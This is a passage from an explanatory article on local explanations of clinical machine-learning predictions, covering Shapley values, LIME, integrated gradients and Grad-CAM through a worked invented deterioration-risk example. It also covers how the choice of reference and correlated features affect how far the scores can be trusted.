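# Feature importance, sample importance and counterfactuals as explanations of clinical machine-learning predictions

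## What is a local explanation, and why would a clinician want one?

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes data about a patient and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death within thirty days or a sudden worsening on the ward in the next few hours. Many newer models use machine learning, in which the program derives its rule from the records of past patients instead of getting it from an expert. The doctor or nurse who sees the probability often cannot tell how the program arrived at it. A local explanation is an account of one prediction for one patient. It may be a set of scores for the importance of each item in the patient's data (feature importance), a list of past patients whose records influenced the prediction (sample importance), or the smallest change in the data that would alter the prediction (a counterfactual explanation).

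Such models are now common in US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a national survey, that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients. However, the definition of predictive AI covers traditional statistics as well as machine learning, and predictions of missed appointments as well as patient deterioration, so the survey does not show how many of the models have workings that a clinician could not follow.

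### What a model learns from

The inputs to a model are its features: age, a blood result, a single pixel of an X-ray. Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024), in *Trust me if you can*, a survey of models that predict how cancers respond to drugs, set out the usual recipe for learning from them, supervised learning. Each of N past cases supplies a pair (x, y), where x is the list of the patient's features and y is what happened. The developer picks a family of possible rules and a loss function l, which measures how far a rule's answer h(x) lies from the recorded outcome y. Training then searches the family for the rule h with the smallest average loss:

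average loss = (1/N) × [ l(h(x₁), y₁) + l(h(x₂), y₂) + … + l(h(x_N), y_N) ]

Training selects whichever rule best fits the recorded outcomes, whether or not that rule reflects physiology. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific artifacts in chest X-rays rather than on signs of the disease. It also notes that an explanation of a predictive model describes the associations the model has learned, which may not be causal.

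### An invented patient and an eight-row model

The examples here use a very small model, with an invented hospital, patient and numbers. The model predicts whether a patient on a general ward will deteriorate from three yes/no features: age over 75 (A), high lactate (L) and high respiratory rate (R). Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The three features allow eight combinations, so training consists of sorting past patients into eight groups and recording the percentage of each group who deteriorated. (If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, that percentage minimizes the average loss.) An alert fires at a risk of 50% or more.

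| Features present | Predicted risk (%) | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No |
| A | 40 | No |
| L | 16 | No |
| R | 22 | No |
| A + L | 46 | No |
| A + R | 52 | Yes |
| L + R | 52 | Yes |
| A + L + R | 58 | Yes |

This patient has all three features, so the model returns 58 and the alert fires. The 58 comes from 12 past patients with the same three features, 7 of whom deteriorated.

The choice of features is fairly realistic. In the *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (2025), respiratory measures and the urgency category that staff assign on arrival had the most influence on predicted deterioration, and laboratory results added some detail.

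Even with only eight rows, the effect of high lactate depends on the patient's other features. It adds 6 points to the risk of a patient with none of the other features (from 10 to 16), 30 points for a patient whose only other feature is a high respiratory rate (22 to 52), and 6 points for a patient who has a high respiratory rate and is over 75 (52 to 58). A doctor therefore couldn't tell from any single row how much lactate contributed to the 58.

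### When nobody can read the calculation

The lookup table is a glass-box model, meaning its calculation is simple enough that it can serve as the explanation. But a table for thirty yes/no features would need more than a billion rows, nearly all of them with no past patients, so practical models use a formula that can make predictions for combinations nobody has recorded.

Some of those formulas are still readable. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of early warning scores used in hospitals, which follow explicit rules and which nobody regards as needing a separate explanation. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) also counts logistic regression and decision trees as readable, but notes that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural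 network.

A large neural network is harder to interpret. It passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, and may have millions of weights. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar observe in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that writing out a neural network's entire computation does not necessarily make it interpretable, because interpretability depends on how well a person can understand the cause of a prediction. A doctor could check all the arithmetic and know no more about why this patient scored 58.

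For an opaque model like that, developers use post-hoc explanation, a separate procedure run after training that explains the prediction without changing the model. The usual reason for using an opaque model is accuracy. This reason holds for images and free text, where neural networks dominate, but less consistently elsewhere. Lenhof and colleagues found from benchmark studies of drug response that simple models compete with complex ones. Whether high-stakes medicine should accept opaque models with post-hoc explanations at all is still disputed.

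### One patient or all of them

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients. The triage result above is global because it ranks the features across a whole population. Markus and colleagues retell another well-known example, in which Caruana and his co-workers built a readable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The data contained that pattern because, as Padmanabhan and colleagues explain, patients with asthma typically received aggressive care. The pattern was a dangerous guide to who could safely go without such care, and the developers could see this without looking at any individual patient.

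A global explanation may not account for an individual patient's prediction. Respiratory rate may be the most important feature across a hospital's patients, but it cannot be what raised the score of a patient who is breathing normally. Clinicians can apply a global explanation to one patient, but Markus and colleagues note that it will be less accurate than a local one. Imrie and colleagues conclude that clinicians need global explanations to judge the model in general and local explanations to judge individual predictions.

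### Three questions about the 58

Feature importance, also called attribution, shows the doctor which of this patient's data moved the prediction. It gives each feature a score for how far it pushed the risk up or down relative to a reference patient or group. If the reference is a patient with none of the three features, there are 48 points to account for, the rise from 10 to 58. Shapley values and LIME are the best-known ways of producing such scores. When the input is an image, software draws the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map.

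A clinician may also want to know which past patients a prediction is based on. In the invented hospital, these are exactly the 12 patients in the bottom row, and the doctor could read their records. A neural network has no such separate group of patients for each prediction, because every training patient has affected the same weights. Sample importance therefore ranks past patients, either by their similarity to the current one or by their influence, meaning how much the prediction would change if the developer removed that patient from the data and retrained the model. Imrie and colleagues describe two checks a doctor can make using the patients the model treats as similar. If the doctor finds them quite unlike the current patient, the model's logic may be flawed. If the model's predictions for them were wrong, the doctor has less reason to trust the current prediction.

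The doctor may also ask what would have to differ for the prediction to change. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the patient's data, changed as little as possible, that receives a different prediction. Here it means finding the nearest row with a risk below 50. The person it describes usually does not exist. Markus and colleagues cite an example from a model of diabetes risk, in which a patient learns that her risk would have been 51% with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. They think this form suits medicine because clinicians already talk to patients this way. Such a statement describes how the model behaves, and does not imply that lowering a patient's insulin or slowing their breathing would help them.

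Some researchers classify explanations differently. Imrie and colleagues add two classes to these three: tests of whether a model uses some human concept, and simpler models that imitate the original. Markus and colleagues group counterfactuals with past patients because both explain by showing a case. In practice, the three classes are used unevenly. Of the 36 drug-response methods that Lenhof and colleagues reviewed, seven offered feature importance, one offered something like a counterfactual, and none offered sample importance.

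### Faithful, or only convincing

An explanation can be wrong about the model and still look convincing. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Markus and colleagues call this fidelity and split it into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough to work out the model's output). Plausibility is how convincing a clinician finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

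An explanation can easily be faithful or plausible without being both, even in the eight-row table. Age contributes to the patient's score of 58, since the same patient at 60 would have scored 52, and a patient whose only feature is age scores 40 where the reference patient scores 10. A note attributing the 58 entirely to lactate and breathing would therefore be unfaithful, but many doctors would accept it because those two are signs of acute illness and age seems like mere background. In the reverse case, "Asthma lowers the risk" was a faithful statement about the pneumonia model but deeply implausible to any chest physician. That implausibility exposed the model's fault, which an explanation procedure tuned to please doctors would have hidden.

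A reader can catch the false note by checking it against the table. With a neural network, nobody has a true account to check the explanation against, which is why Markus and colleagues regard the evaluation of post-hoc explanations as a problem without a ground truth. This problem doesn't arise with a glass-box model, because the model itself is the explanation.

Clinicians can only judge the explanation they see. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed intensive-care staff competing explanations of the same correct alert, and one senior doctor preferred the version that "fits with my ground truth". Judging an explanation by its plausibility is sensible at a bedside, but it provides no evidence about the model's calculation. Rahman's team also warn that post-hoc methods can supply convincing justifications for wrong predictions.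 *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on clinical questions, contains the same warning about explanations in fluent prose.

### Why clinicians ask

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians about this at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest, which they had not suspected. The emergency staff imagined a patient who seemed generally well but whom the software had ranked as high risk.

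First, the clinicians wanted a way to check the alerts. If an alert and their own impression disagree, a list of the features behind the alert lets them see whether the model has detected something they missed or relied on something irrelevant. For instance, the doctor called to the patient with the 58 might know that the respiratory rate was measured just after the patient had climbed back into bed.

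Explanations can also help clinicians decide what to do next. In the emergency department, where time is short, clinicians saw the important features as pointing to the part of the patient's condition that needed attention. The tool in Rahman's study similarly listed three main factors for each patient, along with up to eight hours' warning of deterioration. Of the 14 doctors and nurses interviewed, 12 said that such an explanation should prompt staff to review the patient and weigh the explanation against everything else they know.

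The Toronto clinicians also consistently saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A doctor who moves a patient to intensive care will have to give reasons, and a model's output of 58 is a poor one by itself. Markus and colleagues add a legal motive, the "right to explanation" that they derive from the European Union's data-protection law.

These interviews involved small groups discussing imagined or staged cases, and the Toronto sample consisted of people already familiar with machine-learning tools. They are decent evidence of what clinicians hope to get from an explanation, but no evidence that they would get it. Some of the Australian staff saw little need for explanations in routine matters such as allocating a bed, and six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Markus and colleagues point out that explanations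 take time to design and read, and may not be worth the effort for a model that has already performed well in practice.

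## How does feature importance explain one patient's prediction?

Feature-importance scores have to account for the 48 points between the reference patient's risk and this patient's 58. The reference prediction plus the scores should come to the patient's own prediction, or close to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share this form, which they wrote as

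g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here φ₀ is the reference prediction, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and zᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. "Present" means the model receives the patient's own value, whether that value is high, low or normal. We need to find one score each for age, lactate and respiratory rate, even though the effect of lactate varies from row to row of the risk table.

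### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players according to what each one contributes. To apply it to a prediction, treat the features as the players and the predicted risk as the winnings. (The same arithmetic can score training patients instead of features, under the name Data Shapley.) Start with the reference patient, add the real patient's features one at a time, and note how much the risk rises at each step. Three features can arrive in six orders:

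| Order of arrival | Age adds | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, lactate, respiratory rate | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Age, respiratory rate, lactate | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Lactate, age, respiratory rate | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Lactate, respiratory rate, age | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Respiratory rate, age, lactate | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Respiratory rate, lactate, age | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **22** | **10** | **16** |

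Lactate adds 30 points only when it comes after respiratory rate and before age. In each of the other five orders it adds 6, so its average contribution is (5 × 6 + 30) / 6 = 10 points.

With more features, it is easier to group the orders by which features came earlier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the general formula for d features:

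φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The value v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The second bracket is the rise in the prediction from adding feature i to S. For lactate, the probability is 1/3 when no features come before it, 1/6 when only age does, 1/6 when only respiratory rate does, and 1/3 when both do. Multiplying each rise by its probability and adding the results gives 6/3 + 6/6 + 30/6 + 6/3 = 10, as before.

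Writing the risk table as a formula shows where those 10 points come from. With A, L and R equal to 1 or 0,

risk = 10 + 30A + 6L + 12R + 24LR − 24ALR

High lactate and a high respiratory rate together add an extra 24 points, and the last term cancels that extra for anyone over 75. Shapley's method splits each term equally among the features in it. Lactate therefore gets its own 6, half of the 24 and a third of the −24, or 6 + 12 − 8 = 10. A doctor who reads "lactate: 10" can't tell that 4 of those points come from lactate's combinations with other features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a grid with a score for each feature by itself and one for each pair. The grid is more informative, but for a model with 30 features it has to include scores for 435 pairs.

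### Why Shapley's average and not some other?

Shapley values always add up. Here 22 + 16 + 10 = 48, which is the rise from 10 to 58. This is the additivity property, also known as efficiency, completeness or local accuracy. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that has it along with three other properties:

- Two features that make the same difference in every combination get equal scores.
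- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If a model is a sum of smaller models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the smaller models.

Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and argued for it from slightly different requirements: additivity, a score of zero for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that lactate adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, lactate's score must not fall.

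Not every plausible method is consistent. Lundberg and colleagues examined an older heuristic for decision trees, due to Saabas, which adds features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. It gives too little credit to features near the top of the tree, so the score of such a feature can fall when the model is changed to rely on it more. Averaging over all the orders prevents this.

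Lundberg and Lee derived their uniqueness theorem from earlier results in game theory, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) objects that they did not prove a closely similar claim. A more important limit for a clinician is that these theorems take v(S) as given. They show how to divide the points once someone has decided what the model predicts when a feature is absent, but not how to make that decision.

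### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Most models need a value for every feature, so software can't simply delete the lactate result. It has to put something in its place. The survey by Sarpong and Commey sets out three common choices, where f is the model:

- **Single reference.** Use one reference patient's values for the absent features: v(S) = f(patient's values in S, reference's values elsewhere). The 22, 16 and 10 came from this choice.
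- **Marginal averaging.** Borrow the absent values from each member of a reference group in turn, whatever else is true of that person, and average the predictions.
- **Conditional averaging.** Average the predictions over people who have the same values as the patient for the features in S.

Marginal and conditional averaging agree if the features are independent, but clinical features rarely are. Suppose the reference group is a ward where everyone is over 75, half the patients have both high lactate and a high respiratory rate, and the other half have neither. The model gives the first half a score of 58 and the second half 40, so the average is 49. For a patient who scores 58, there are now 9 points to divide among the features, and age gets none because everyone in the group shares it.

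With marginal averaging, giving every patient high lactate while leaving their respiratory rate unchanged produces predictions of 46 and 58. These average 52, which is 3 points above the original average of 49. Lactate also adds 3 points if respiratory rate is added first, so its score is 3, and respiratory rate gets the other 6. With conditional averaging, high lactate also tells us that the patient is breathing fast, because the two always occur together on this ward. The expected prediction therefore rises from 49 to 58, and adding respiratory rate afterwards changes nothing. Whichever feature is added first gets all 9 points, so averaging over both orders gives each a score of 4.5.

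Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal averaging measures how the model's output responds to its lactate input, but it did so by running the model on cases with high lactate and normal breathing, and this ward has no such patients. Conditional averaging uses only real patients, but lactate's score then includes what lactate reveals about breathing, so lactate would get some points even if the model ignored it.

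Researchers have argued for both marginal and conditional averaging. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal averaging for almost all purposes, because conditional averaging confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional averaging for managing risk, because a model's predictions for combinations of feature values absent from its training data may be meaningless. For finding out how a model uses its inputs, marginal averaging seems the better choice, because it gives a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use.

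A display labeled "SHAP" may use either conditional or marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but then simplified the calculation by assuming independent features, which turns it into marginal averaging. Readers therefore need the vendor to state which kind of averaging it used.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of present and absent features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Beyond that, the simplest method is to average over a random sample of feature orders. The estimate is right on average but has some error that varies from run to run.

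KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, usually gets a good estimate from fewer predictions, and it works for any model. It treats the scores as the unknowns in a linear regression. The software switches various sets of features off, records the model's predictions, and finds the φ's that fit them best. A combination with k of the d features present gets the weight

weight = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

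where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when no features are present and when all of them are, which forces the fitted formula to give exactly 10 for the reference and exactly 58 for the patient. With three features, each of the six remaining rows has a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 22, 16 and 10. With ten features the weights are very uneven. A combination with one feature present counts 70 times as much as one with five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every combination included, the regression gives the Shapley values exactly. In practice the software tries only a sample of the combinations, so the scores are estimates.

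TreeSHAP avoids the sampling, but works only for models built from decision trees. These models are common in medicine because they handle tables of patient data well. A decision tree checks a series of conditions on the features, such as whether the lactate is above a threshold, and the result of the last check leads to a prediction. A large model adds up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees.

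In the original algorithm, as Lundberg and colleagues describe it, the software goes down each tree and follows the patient's answer when a question concerns a feature that is present in the combination. If the feature is absent, the software takes both branches and averages them, weighting each by the share of training patients who went that way. It handles all the combinations at once by recording what proportion of them would reach each endpoint. The running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of endpoints in a tree and D the greatest depth. Their model of death over twenty years had 79 features and 6,765 trees with a maximum depth of 4, which comes to about 1.7 million steps, far fewer than the roughly 6 × 10²³ combinations of 79 features. For a kidney-disease model with 333 features, they estimated that sampling methods would have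 needed almost two days of processor time to explain the dataset with little random error.

A second variant uses marginal averaging over a set of background patients. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), this variant had become the software's default. The paper also found that the original variant approximates conditional averages imperfectly and that its scores depend on the trees' internal structure. The second variant's scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two models that always make the same predictions get the same scores.

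### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum for cases close to the one at hand. Their method works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random sets of features.
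2. Get the model's prediction f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the real case, π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the case and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Find the linear formula g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, using no more than K features so that a person can read it.

Each feature's score is its coefficient in g. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. This correlation is very hard to notice from accuracy figures, but would be easy to notice if an explanation listed the ID number alongside symptoms.

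The risk table is small enough to use all eight rows as the altered copies. If every row has the same weight, the best linear fit is

risk ≈ 10 + 24A + 18R + 12L

The scores are 24 for age, 18 for respiratory rate and 12 for lactate. Each score is the average amount the feature adds to the four possible combinations of the other two, including the empty one. Lactate adds 6, 6, 30 and 6, which averages 12. In game theory this average is called the Banzhaf value. It weights every combination equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every order of adding the features equally. Each score is 2 points higher than the Shapley value, so the scores add up to 54 instead of 48. The fitted formula gives this patient a risk of 64, but the model predicts 58.

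LIME's closeness weights change these scores. If each feature switched off cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the scores become 14.6 for age, 15.8 for respiratory rate and 9.8 for lactate. Respiratory rate now ranks first because the copies most like the patient have the most influence, and age makes little difference among them. Switching off age alone would lower this patient's predicted risk by only 6 points. A developer who chooses σ therefore decides how much influence the less similar copies have. Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME for setting such weights by rule of thumb, because its scores are then not guaranteed to be additive or consistent.

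Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear formula will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. In the equal-weight fit, the formula accounts for 88% of the variation among the eight rows. Its worst error is for a younger patient with high lactate and a high respiratory rate, for whom the formula gives 40 and the model gives 52. A fit statistic like this would be useful in any LIME display.

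### Gradients and integrated gradients

KernelSHAP and LIME use only the model's inputs and outputs. With a neural network, software can also use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Training a network already relies on gradients, so computing them takes little compute.

A gradient can be calculated by allowing A, L and R to take any value between 0 and 1 in the formula for the risk table, as if each feature could be partly present. At the patient's values, the gradient is 6 for age, 6 for lactate and 12 for respiratory rate. These add up to 24, only half of the 48 points to be explained. The gradient describes how small changes to this patient's values would affect the risk, and shows little about how the risk rose from 10 to 58.

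A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature raised the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it produced the whole rise. Similarly, a patient's lactate could get no credit if it is so high that a further increase no longer affects the predicted risk.

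Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the gradient all the way from a reference x′ to the patient x and add up the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient, and all the features change together along a straight line. In the running example, the gradient for age is 30 − 24α², which is 30 at the start, 24 halfway and 6 at the end, and averages 22. The gradient for lactate is 6 + 24α(1 − α), which averages 10, and for respiratory rate it is 12 + 24α(1 − α), which averages 16. In practice, software sums the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

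The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so integrated gradients has the additivity property. It agrees with the Shapley values here because the formula is simple, with no feature squared or put through a curve. Sundararajan and colleagues show a case where the two methods differ. The output is the smaller of two features, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first feature is always the smaller along the straight line from the reference to the input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

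They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. As with Shapley values, these conditions don't determine which reference to use. Many programs use all zeros, which in a table of vital signs would represent a patient with no pulse.

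### Heat maps for medical images

Even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many for an exact Shapley calculation. LIME reduces the number of features by dividing the image into patches of similar pixels and greying out whole patches at a time. Most other image methods use gradients. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) observe in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that medical imaging has mostly used post-hoc methods, and local explanations more than global ones.

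The oldest and simplest heat map is gradient saliency, which colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, with larger gradients shown brighter. The brightest pixels are those where a slight change in shade would alter the prediction most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, but the maps tend to look speckled, and they have the flat-region problem described above. SmoothGrad, a common fix for the speckle, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

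*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces smoother maps by working with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. The last scanning layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM has three steps:

1. For each feature map k, average the gradient of the prediction over all positions in the map. This gives a weight wₖ for how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the prediction.
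2. At each position, add up the maps after multiplying each one by its weight, and replace any negative total with zero: heat = max(0, w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …).
3. Stretch the result to the size of the original image and lay it over the picture as colours.

A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might use two patterns, haziness and a metal marker. Haziness has a value of 4 in the lower right of the image and a weight of 0.5. The marker has a value of 2 in the upper left and a weight of −0.3. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a heat of 2 in the lower right and −0.6 in the upper left. Negative heat is set to zero, so the marker doesn't appear on the map even though it lowered the prediction.

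The grids are much coarser than the image, so the map shows only a rough area. *Grad-CAM* also describes a version that adds detail by multiplying this map by a fine-grained gradient map. Even then, the heat map shows only where in the image the evidence was, and a radiologist has to guess what the network found there. Grad-CAM scores also don't add up to the prediction, so they can't be read as points of risk like the 22, 16 and 10.

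### What a clinician would see

For a table of patient data, the usual picture is a waterfall plot. It starts at the reference prediction, has one bar for each feature, and ends at the patient's predicted risk. The colour of each bar shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. For the invented patient, the plot would start at 10 and rise by 22, 16 and 10 to reach 58.

Padmanabhan and colleagues chart how much each feature contributed to the prediction for one patient in a public heart-disease dataset. The type of chest pain had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability by 15 percentage points. The slope of one segment of the exercise heart tracing raised it by 14 points. Together, all the features put the patient's predicted probability about 19 points below the average. The researchers warn that the average patient used as the reference may not resemble a typical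 clinical case.

Some waterfall plots use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. Many models work on this scale internally. The invented patient's Shapley values in log-odds are 1.15 for age, 0.84 for respiratory rate and 0.53 for lactate. The ranking is the same, but a reader who took 0.53 to mean 53 percentage points would be badly wrong.

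*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP on real records from a hospital in Southampton, England. Its model predicts, when a patient is admitted, which of four "discharge pathways" they will need on leaving, from no extra support (Pathway 0) to the greatest needs (Pathway 3). The study used 51,754 hospital stays of more than two days. The model consists of decision trees, and its inputs include age, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, and earlier stays and discharges. Given one patient who needed onward care and one who didn't, it ranks the one who needed care higher about 92% of the time.

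The team computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for each prediction. Their published bar chart combines the scores for all the patients in a test group. Each bar represents one kind of information, such as arrival transport, and coloured segments divide it by pathway. Because Shapley values add up, the team could merge related inputs into one bar, such as two records of the specialties that had treated the patient before. The bars use the size of each score without its sign, so a reader can see that arrival transport matters, especially for Pathway 0, but not whether arriving by ambulance raised or lowered a prediction.

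Patients' previous stays and discharges mattered most, followed by information from triage in the emergency department. The year of admission was also important, which the team attribute to changes in hospital policy and disruption from the Covid pandemic. A hospital would want to know about this dependence before using the model in a later year.

The study used past records, and the team had not yet shown the scores to clinicians. They plan to design an interface with the hospital's care and discharge teams. They describe how staff might use the scores for a single patient. If the model unexpectedly predicts Pathway 3 and the discharge history has a large score, a nurse could check that history and find that the patient went home on Pathway 1 or 2 last time and may now need more help.

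## How far can feature-importance scores be trusted?

A nurse who rereads a patient's discharge history because it has a large importance score is assuming that the history drove the prediction. She can misunderstand the model even if the software calculated the score correctly. A setting she can't see, such as the choice of reference, may have determined which feature ranked first, or the score may not mean what she thinks it means.

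### Changing the reference

The scores so far have mostly compared the invented patient with someone who has none of the three features. A ward for elderly patients might reasonably prefer a reference patient who is over 75. That reference has a risk of 40, which leaves only 18 points to explain, and age gets none of them. These are the patient's Shapley values against four different references:

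| Reference patient has | Reference risk (%) | Age | Respiratory rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 10 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Age over 75 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| High lactate | 16 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| High respiratory rate | 22 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

All four rows are correct. A feature that the patient shares with the reference always scores zero, so "age: 0" means only that age doesn't set this patient apart from the reference. The model may still use age. This zero does little harm if the display names the reference and the clinician cares about that comparison. Staff on the elderly ward probably want to know why this patient is at higher risk than the others, which the second row shows.

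A good reference is harder to choose with real data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested whether integrated gradients scores could predict how a model would respond to small changes. They used two references, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The average reference generally did worse, but both often did little better than guessing. The researchers saw no way to tell in advance which reference would suit a task without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

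### Changing the neighbourhood

LIME needs no reference patient, but its scores depend on the neighbourhood. With all eight rows of the risk table counting equally, age came first with 24 points. Suppose the developer keeps only the patient and the three rows that differ from the patient in one feature. The best linear fit becomes

risk ≈ 34 + 6A + 12R + 6L

Respiratory rate now comes first with 12 points, and age has fallen from 24 to 6, level with lactate.

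A fit statistic would not reveal the problem. The narrow formula fits perfectly because it has four numbers to fit four rows, yet it predicts a risk of 34 for a patient with none of the features, while the model predicts 10. The wide formula matches the model for that patient but not for the patient whose prediction is being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues regard it as well understood that scores from local methods may be unreliable for any question that extends beyond the neighbourhood.

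The narrow formula suits a doctor who wonders whether a single wrong measurement set off the alert. Only a wrong respiratory rate could have done so, since correcting it would bring the risk down to 46. An easy safeguard is to fit the formula at several widths and warn the reader if the top feature changes.

### Correlated features and impossible patients

Consider again the ward where everyone is over 75 and where high lactate and a high respiratory rate always occur together. Marginal averaging relies on predictions for patients with only one of the two signs, who don't exist on this ward. If the training data came from the same ward, nothing in them would determine what the model predicts for such cases. Four models could therefore agree about every real patient and get very different scores:

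| Model | Risk with neither sign | Risk with both | Risk with high lactate only | Risk with high respiratory rate only | Lactate score | Respiratory rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 58 | 46 | 52 | 3 | 6 |
| Uses lactate, ignores respiratory rate | 40 | 58 | 58 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| Uses respiratory rate, ignores lactate | 40 | 58 | 40 | 58 | 0 | 9 |
| Erratic on impossible patients | 40 | 58 | 100 | 0 | 29.5 | −20.5 |

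From the last row, a doctor would conclude that fast breathing had lowered this patient's risk by 20 points. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a general result of this kind for models with two features that always have the same value. By changing a model's predictions only for impossible cases, where the two features differ, they can give it the scores of another model that predicts the same risk for the patient.

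Conditional averaging gives each feature 4.5 points in all four models, including the two that ignore one of the features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that the game-theoretic question behind these scores doesn't match the uses people propose for them. It advises against using the scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

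Correlated features cause problems for importance scores even when no model predicts erratically. The second and third models in the table are equally accurate on this ward, and retraining could produce either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of the features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. One model relies more on lactate and the other more on respiratory rate, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them, while a stable one has to stay the same. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves that pair unranked.

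To address this, the paper proposes averaging the scores over many retrained models. Averaging the scores from the second and third models gives lactate and respiratory rate 4.5 points each, and the average varies less at random as more models are included. However, it describes the models as a group, and the doctor wanted to know about the one that raised the alert.

Giving correlated features a single joint score seems better for a clinician. Lactate and respiratory rate together get 9 points in every row of the table, whatever the model predicts for impossible patients. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that separate scores can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. Someone still has to choose the groups, which is harder when features are only partly correlated.

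### Credit for features that could not have mattered

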